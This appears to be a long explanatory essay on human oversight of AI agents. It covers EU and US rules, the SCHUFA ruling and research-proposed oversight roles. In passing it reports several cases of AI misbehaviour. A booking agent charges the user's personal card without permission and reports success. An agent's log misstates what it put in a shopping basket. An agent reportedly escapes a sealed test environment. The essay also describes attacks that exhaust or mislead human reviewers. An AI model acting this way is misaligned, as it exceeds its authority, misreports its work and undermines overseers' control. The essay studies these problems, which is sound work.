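- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. The law therefore makes the developer responsible for making oversight possible and the organisation using the system responsible for carrying it out.

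An agent that organises workshops is probably not high-risk. The high-risk category covers uses such as employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, so the Secretary Agent could qualify if the head of the group used it to shortlist job applicants.

The requirements fit a system that produces one recommendation at a time better than they fit an agent, whose actions may take effect before anyone can override them. Baum and colleagues think the law can accommodate agents if one interprets "unexpected performance" to include harmful patterns across many actions, and if overseers do much of their work before the agent acts. They leave open whether writing detailed rules for an agent could count as a substantial modification, which would give the person who wrote them all the legal duties of a provider.

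Article 14 also lists what overseers must be able to do without specifying what they must do. The requirement that oversight be effective ought to close this gap, but regulators have not yet shown how they will judge effectiveness.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone high-risk systems, meaning those not built into products such as medical devices. An amending regulation, which entered into force six days before that deadline, moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. AI built into products has a separate timetable. Knowledge Centre Data & Society's *EU AI Act timeline* lists human oversight, risk management and data quality among the obligations that begin on the new date.

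### When a human decision doesn't count

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation might try to avoid this rule by having an employee sign off on whatever the computer recommends.

The EU's Court of Justice considered a version of this problem in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been unable to get a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and the agency refused to give details. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

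The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it.

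Under the ruling, the protection still applies when a human makes the final decision but an earlier automated step largely determines the outcome. Similar reasoning might apply to a hiring system that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe, in which an AI system scores recorded interviews, the employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists the candidates for the next round. If a manager then signed the list without looking at the interviews, her signature would probably not make the selection a human decision.

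The Court didn't say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. As with permission prompts, a high rate of agreement with the score would prove little by itself. It would help to know whether the reviewer had other information and ever used it to reach a different conclusion.

The GDPR permits automated decisions in some circumstances, such as when they are necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. People can then ask for human intervention and contest the decision, but the employee who reviews the complaint may defer to the score that produced it.

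### Human judgment in weapons

The United States uses a looser phrase for weapons. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so the rule doesn't require a person to approve each target.

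The US government told a United Nations meeting in 2018 that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation, and that judgment doesn't require manual control. A commander could exercise judgment by studying the area, choosing the weapon, and limiting where and for how long it operates. To support this, the directive requires testing and training, and senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before they are developed and again before they are used.

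Supporters of meaningful human control prefer "control" to "judgment", which they consider vaguer and more passive. The two standards overlap more than this suggests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can be in control without making a decision just before each attack, as long as the weapon responds to the right reasons and somebody understands it properly. They doubt that current military procedures guarantee such understanding. Before using an autonomous weapon, a commander would have to assess, among other things, its accuracy, whether it can comply with the laws of war in that place, the risk of enemy tampering, and whether anyone could switch it off in time.

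In the SCHUFA ruling, the Court asked what determined the outcome for a particular applicant. The American directive allows the human contribution to come earlier, in decisions about when and how to use the weapon, even if a machine then selects the target. This is more realistic for systems that act too fast for anyone to review, as many AI agents do. But because the directive requires "appropriate" human judgment, the military decides how much is enough, and an outsider would find it hard to show that a commander had exercised too little.

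### Do oversight rules make bad systems acceptable?

Some critics think that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people are generally bad at the oversight these policies require. Later tests of people supervising AI agents mostly support this. Green's more serious charge is that promising oversight helps governments adopt flawed or controversial algorithms. Officials can answer every doubt about a system by pointing to the person who will check it, and that person is convenient to blame when the system goes wrong.

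Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision at hand and give evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and reject it.

A defender of the AI Act could reply that, besides human oversight, it requires developers to manage risks and use suitable data, so they can't offer a human reviewer as a substitute for a sound system. Abolishing the oversight rule wouldn't necessarily keep flawed systems out of use, and it might leave nobody with the authority to stop them. The SCHUFA case also suggests that courts can recognize when a human decision is only nominal.

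This reply answers the claim that oversight rules are useless, but it doesn't defeat Green's main argument. A law that requires only a trained person and a stop button would still lend credibility to a system that nobody can supervise. A regulator could avoid this by making the developer plant errors and report how many the overseers catch, which would be close to what Green proposes. Baum and colleagues are much more hopeful about oversight, but they similarly conclude that deployment of a high-risk agent should wait if nobody can oversee it effectively.

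### The British call for an agreement

On 30 November 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI may soon improve itself without human direction (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

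Governments could sign such a statement while meaning different things by "control". One might require a person to approve every important action, while another might accept a commander's judgment before an attack as enough. The independent checks could matter more than the principle if they test whether overseers notice when a system should be stopped and are able to stop it.

*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law on AI. A parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September.

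## What new human roles have been proposed?

The law can require a competent overseer without specifying what that person should do. Researchers have proposed four roles. The overseer could write the agent's rules in advance, review its work with much better support, stay in conversation with it throughout, or prevent it from making certain decisions. Researchers have tested only parts of these proposals, so the case for each still rests largely on argument.

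### The person as rule-setter

To avoid the dilemma of reactive oversight, Baum and colleagues propose that people do most of their overseeing before an agent starts work. The principal writes a "normative agenda", the agent acts within it, and the principal then inspects what happened and revises the agenda for the next round. They draw on a model from the management writer Peter Drucker, in which a manager sets goals and limits beforehand, stays out of the way during the work, and assesses the results.

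An agenda has four kinds of content. For the Secretary Agent, which handles the correspondence of the head of a research group, it might include:

- purposes, such as answering routine messages within a day and putting students ahead of journalists;
- boundaries on what the agent may do, such as arranging meetings but never sending out an unpublished manuscript;
- considerations to weigh when no rule settles a case, such as the fact that students depend on her supervision even though they tend to ask late;
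- triggers for asking her, such as any message about illness, or a third refusal to a student in one week.

The last trigger would catch a run of refusals to students before it grew into a pattern.

Considerations are needed because rules can't cover every case. Suppose a user lets her agent decline unsolicited interview requests, and an old collaborator who is writing an article sends one. She would want to accept, but she wouldn't have thought to list that exception. An agent that is also given her reason for the rule, which is to protect her time from strangers, has some chance of getting this right.

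Much of the agenda follows from roles she already has. Her university's confidentiality policy binds her as a member of staff, and she owes her students time as their supervisor. These roles can conflict. If a student needs urgent help on the day a funder expects a report, she has to decide which comes first, and she may not realise there is a conflict until it happens.

The agenda has no effect unless something makes the agent follow it. Training can make the agent responsive to the reasons in the agenda. Developers can also build limits into the agent, such as a separate module that checks each proposed action, or place limits outside it, such as a mail server that won't send anything from a folder of unpublished work.

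Next, she inspects the agent's work. At forty items an hour, the agent handles about 1,600 in a working week. An hour of review on Friday afternoon would give her a little over two seconds for each, so she needs software that groups them and shows, for example, whom the agent refused and how often. Baum and colleagues expect inspection to reveal commitments she never wrote down, conflicts the agenda left open, and objections from people the agent has dealt with. She might not realize how much she cares about supervision until she sees a list of refusals.

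The process can fail in four ways, and each could leave a student without a meeting:

| Failure | What happened | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda never mentioned students | The head of the group |
| Translation | She wrote that students come first unless a deadline is near, but the software kept only the part about deadlines | The developer |
| Compliance | The agent had the right rule and refused the student anyway | The developer |
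| Inspection | The log showed a month of refusals, but she never opened it | The head of the group, or the developer if nobody could have read the log |

The head of the group has to tell these failures apart, even though the student can't. If she responds to every failure by adding a rule, she will fix the first kind but not an agent that doesn't follow the rules it already has. A translation failure can also come from a delay, as when a change she makes on Friday doesn't reach the running agent until the following month.

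Her job takes some self-knowledge, because she has to put into words what she has always done without thinking. It also takes regular time, and Baum and colleagues warn that the arrangement will fail if her employer treats that time as optional. They suggest letting her test a draft agenda on simulated messages before the agent handles real ones. The agent needs skill too, because it has to find the morally relevant details in a noisy mailbox. Baum and colleagues cite a finding by Kilov and colleagues that language models do well on tidy descriptions of ethical problems but struggle to pick out such details in a noisy context.

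Nobody yet knows how well people write agendas in practice, or how much they can inspect before their attention fades. Evidence from coding agents is mixed. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single actions, which suggests that they have opinions worth asking for in advance. But nearly all of those who wrote standing rules for its command-line version had one that allowed practically anything. People who write such a rule, or who never change the developer's default agenda, are rule-setters in name only.

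### The person as supported reviewer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose keeping the reviewer's job but changing the conditions people do it in. They list more than twenty measures, some for developers to build and others for employers to adopt.

Several of the measures deliberately slow the reviewer down. She might have to record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, or state the assumption behind her approval. Other measures save her attention. The agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, and software could check whatever doesn't need judgment. Displays would help her catch up on what the agent is doing after she has looked away. Employers would enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, divide long watches into shifts, and have reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. They would also drop output targets that reward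 quick approval, and choose reviewers who gain nothing by approving.

Of these, deliberate pauses have some of the most direct evidence, though the results are mixed. In research summarised in *AI Watchdog* (2026), pauses reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did when people had a single decision to make. But three versions of the pause did not reduce it in a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. The pauses did especially little for people who don't much enjoy thinking hard, who may need them most.

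Approving an agent's plan differs from making a single decision. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ahana Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a mistake, such as a missing step. Before giving their verdict, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a crucial step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

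Participants who were asked about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, but the difference was statistically significant only when compared with the what-if group, not with the group that got no questions. A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants, suggests that the questions about assumptions made people less accurate. But it also shows people doing better on the faulty plans than on the sound ones, the reverse of the raw figures. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards, in which case the questions helped. Participants rated getting both kinds of question as the most helpful, although it didn't significantly reduce their mistakes, so employers shouldn't choose such measures based on which ones reviewers like.

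Researchers have tested better displays in small trials. In one trial, a checklist built by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saved reviewers time but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi support rotation, breaks and shifts with research on fatigue, but report no trial of their own with people who supervise AI agents.

The case for practice without AI depends partly on how quickly skills fade. The Polish study in which doctors found growths less often after their clinics introduced AI is weaker evidence of skill loss than it first seemed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists other researchers' published objections: the Polish study covered only nineteen doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of growths found per examination didn't fall significantly.

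An experiment with logic puzzles helps clarify what practice should involve. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked a simulated assistant for help did worse once it was gone. Their later skill depended more on how much reasoning they had still done themselves than on how often they had asked for help. People who find puzzles hard may also ask for more help, so the assistant may not have caused all of the difference. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people left less of the thinking to an AI when they got feedback on how their recent use affected their own practice.

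These experiments concern learning a new skill over a short period, whereas an overseer has to maintain an existing one for years. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) recommends alternating between working with and without AI, but doesn't test whether this preserves people's skills. If the puzzle result carries over, a reviewer might not need whole days without AI. She could instead attempt each problem before looking at the agent's answer, which is also one of the deliberate pauses.

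Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also propose planting known errors in the agent's work and counting how many the reviewer catches. This resembles Anthropic's trial with planted commands, but it would take place in people's ordinary jobs. A reviewer who misses planted errors could get a break, a different task or more training. The measure would be rough for any one person, though. Someone who catches half of all errors on average would usually catch between 40 and 60 of 100 planted ones, and planting that many would take ten weeks at two per workday. An employer could learn more quickly by pooling a team's results.

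An employer could also use the same data to deny a tired reviewer her bonus. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that a measure tends to stop working once it becomes a target. A reviewer who knows about the planted errors might learn to recognise them, or might reject more items overall.

Even a well-rested reviewer must know the work well enough to do it and have evidence beyond the agent's own account. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' sessions, the log recorded the agent putting three items in a shopping basket. The participant believed the log, but the basket held only two. Attackers may exploit reviewers' reliance on such accounts. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Google DeepMind expects attacks that wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. Pauses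 can also become routine, for example if a reviewer types "nothing" every time a form asks what would change her mind.

### The person as continuing collaborator

Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, define alignment as a continuing process in which people and AI systems build, maintain and repair a shared understanding. Developers usually try to finish alignment before release by training the model on people's feedback. Long and Chilton argue that this can't be enough for an agent, because people often don't know what they want until they see what the agent produces. On this view, clarifying questions, pauses and ways of correcting the agent are part of how people align it.

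The acronym stands for specification, process, evaluation, adaptation and recalibration. Long and Chilton take the first three from Terry and colleagues and add the last two, which concern what happens over repeated use. Their running example is a user at Columbia University in New York who needs an "affordable and convenient" flight to a conference near Washington.

In specification, the user and the agent agree on what those words mean. The agent proposes that they mean a flight from LaGuardia to the airport nearest the conference, for under $400, leaving between nine and six. The user replies that JFK is fine if it saves at least $100, and the agent revises its criteria before it books anything.

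Process is about when the agent should act and when it should ask. Suppose an agent is booking a flight and the company's payment account has expired, so it uses the personal card saved on the booking page and reports that everything is set. The user has a flight, but authorised only the booking, not a change in who pays for it. The agent should have stopped to ask, even if it was sure it had chosen the right flight.

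Evaluation concerns whether the user can tell if the agent succeeded. A message with only "Your flight is confirmed" doesn't help the user much. A better one would include the price, a note that the flight lands half an hour after the requested time, and a button for finding an earlier flight.

Adaptation is about what the agent should carry over to the next trip. A user who agrees to pay with the personal card once, as a stopgap, may do so again because it is convenient, and end up regularly lending money to their employer. Long and Chilton want the agent to ask whether such arrangements should continue, and to store preferences where the user can edit them.

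Recalibration is a change in how much the user relies on the agent. After several good trips, a user may read only the summary and let the agent book any flight under $400. This is sensible only if the agent handles such bookings reliably. The agent can help by stating its limits, for example that it hasn't saved a preference for future trips.

A collaborator needs less technical knowledge than a reviewer, because most of the questions are about what she wants. But she needs to see what the agent has assumed and what it remembers. The role is a poor fit for questions she can't answer from her preferences, such as whether a command will delete the wrong files.

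*SPEAR* is a position paper and includes no experiment. One of its premises has some support, since Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's idea of a correct result shifted while the agent was working. But they also cite a study by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning didn't lead them to trust the agent appropriately. People can also take part without thinking or having much control. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed a student who pointed out that a long exchange with an AI can be mindless if the person contributes only "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever didn't work.

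### The person who keeps the decision

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. The other proposals accept that agents will act on their own and try to improve what people do around them.

Mitchell and colleagues describe five levels of AI autonomy. At the first, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that programmers wrote. At the third, it chooses which tools to use and how, and at the fourth, it decides whether to continue. At all four of these levels, people still decide which functions exist, so they can, for example, block all contact with outsiders. At the fifth, the model writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues call an agent fully autonomous if it can do this beyond limits set in advance,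 because it might then build a way around whatever people had blocked.

They reach their conclusion by considering how more autonomy would affect fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency. More autonomy could help or harm some of these. For example, it may save time if the agent is accurate, but if the agent is inaccurate, somebody will have more mistakes to find and fix. They find that the risks to privacy, safety and security grow as people give up control. They see benefits in partial autonomy but no clear benefit in going from there to full autonomy.

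Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared several warning systems and found the error. Those people had the authority to wait and a source of information other than the faulty computer, and anyone left in charge of a decision needs both. But one case doesn't show that people generally improve on machines. At Three Mile Island, operators shut off emergency pumps that the reactor needed.

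Some researchers want full autonomy because it might teach us about human intelligence or make up for human irrationality. Others hope that artificial general intelligence, which they expect to be fully autonomous, will help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that if anyone builds such a system, people should still keep some control over it. This is reasonable, but a developer can't tell from it how much control is enough.

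Mitchell and colleagues' definition of a fully autonomous agent is hard to apply to coding agents, which routinely write and run new code. If a sealed test environment counts as a limit set in advance, an agent inside it is only partly autonomous. But if the agent finds a way out, as an OpenAI agent did in July 2026, it was fully autonomous all along without anyone knowing. A developer who wants to avoid building a fully autonomous agent therefore has to show that the limits will hold, and Mitchell and colleagues call for new methods of verifying this.

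Feng and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent differently, as one that its user can do nothing to control except switch off. An agent that writes its own code but waits for approval before running it would fall below their top level, while one with a short, fixed list of tools could reach it.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The certifier, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluator METR, or a company, would run its own private tests and then issue the certificate or send the agent back. Other developers and other agents could read the certificate before dealing with the agent. Someone assembling a team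 of agents could use the certificates to avoid choosing only agents that wait for instructions or only agents that never consult anyone.

A certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. If the developer gave the agent a tool for changing databases, the developer would have to apply again, because the agent would meet new situations in which it should ask. Feng and colleagues would allow a quicker procedure for small changes.

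Certification could make it easier to enforce a decision reserved for a human, because enforcement wouldn't depend on the developer's word. However, it would show only that the agent asks for approval, not that the person who answers has read the request, or that the user is a person at all. Users could also undo it with one overly broad standing rule, which would turn an agent certified to have an approver into one that has only an observer. If the certifier were a company, it would also depend on fees from the developers it judges.

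Some products already give people more control over the decisions left to them than a yes-or-no prompt does. The *Singapore Consensus* describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a person to confirm an action, or can hand back control so the person can change the details or add context before anything happens. Changing details or adding context is harder to do without thinking than confirming an action.

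### What does asking cost?

Each decision left to a person takes time, most of it spent waiting for them to respond. Suppose an agent needs 30 minutes for a task and stops four times for approval. If the user answers in one minute each time, the task takes 34 minutes. If each answer takes 25 minutes, the task takes 130. Making the agent ten times faster would only cut that to 103 minutes. As agents get faster, waiting for people takes up a larger share of the total time, and the temptation to remove that wait grows.

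Competition adds to this temptation. "If we do not use AI tools, we will be behind," a graduate student told Dissanayake and colleagues. The student was talking about whether to use AI at all, but a company deciding whether to keep its approval steps faces the same problem. It bears the whole delay, while outsiders get some of the benefit of avoiding accidents. Each company might therefore drop its approval steps even if all the companies would rather keep theirs.

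A rule that bound every competitor would remove this disadvantage, at least within its jurisdiction. A voluntary certificate would do so only if customers, insurers or regulators insisted on it. Rotation, weekly inspection and practice without AI face the same pressure, because they take up working hours now and prevent harm later, if at all.

The delay from consulting a person is easy to exaggerate, though. Repairing an agent's mistakes also takes time, and asking a person only before consequential steps may hold up the work very little. But when a task runs overnight, an agent that stops at 11 p.m. may wait nine hours for an answer, unless its user anticipated the question.

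### Which role suits which task?

Zhu and Cai propose a rule of thumb called justified delegation, which says that people should widen what an agent may do only as far as the evidence supports. They should have evidence that the agent's authority has limits, that somebody or something will detect failures, that recovery is safe, and that people can exercise real control. How much evidence is enough depends on how long the task is, whether it can be undone, and how easy it is to check.

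| Role | Length of task | Reversibility | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-setter | Long or repeated, so one round can improve the next | Mistakes should be repairable, because some rules come from experience | Patterns must show up in the log |
| Supported reviewer | Short, or divisible into batches | Review must come before anything irreversible | Checking must be much easier than doing |
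| Collaborator | Short enough to stay involved | Drafts and proposals she can still change | She recognises a good result when she sees it |
| Keeper of the decision | Any length, if the decisions are few | Most useful where nobody can undo the action | She needs information from outside the agent |

Coding is favourable in most of these respects, which is one reason agents spread there first. But tests cover only part of what a program should do, and an agent that writes its own tests may repeat the mistakes it made in the code.

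The more often an agent repeats a task, the more likely it is to fail at least once. An agent that does a daily job correctly 99 per cent of the time has only about an 8 per cent chance of getting through 250 working days without a failure, if each day is independent. Its rule-setter should therefore expect failures and decide beforehand which ones would be unacceptable. Zhu and Cai add that standing permission needs an expiry date, since the policies and people around the agent will change.

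The proposals conflict in some places. If an agenda improves every week, each revision might require a new application for a certificate that covers a particular set of prompts. A certifier could avoid this by testing only the fixed limits and the conditions for asking, and leaving the rest of the agenda free to change. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also want reviewers who don't benefit from approval, but the principal who writes an agenda and the collaborator who wants a flight both do. Nobody will appoint an independent reviewer for everyday errands, but somebody should appoint one for a company's payments.

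The proposals also differ, less obviously, over how much friction users should face. Long and Chilton's agent learns its user's preferences and so needs to ask less, while Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi want some questions to stay awkward. The payment example suggests which questions an agent can learn to skip. It can safely learn a preference from use, such as a traveller's willingness to use JFK to save $100, because a wrong guess costs only a taxi ride. But it shouldn't infer permission to charge her own card from the same kind of evidence, because permissions should change only when somebody deliberately changes them.

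With that division, the roles fit together fairly well. The head of the research group could keep a few decisions for herself, such as releasing unpublished work, and have the mail server enforce this. Her agenda would set the rules for the rest, including when the agent must ask her. Discussing awkward cases would help her find gaps in the agenda, and a few planted messages would test whether she inspects the log. All of this would have to fit into the same few hours of her week, so she would probably have to give the agent less work than it could handle.

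Suppose she wanted the agent to choose next year's doctoral students, a task that is unfavourable in every respect. The work would take months, the rejected applicants would go elsewhere, and nobody could find out how well they would have done. Baum and colleagues would postpone the deployment until someone could oversee it effectively, and under Zhu and Cai's rule the agent would have no authority to decide. She could still have it summarise the applications, provided she read enough of them herself to notice what the summaries left out.
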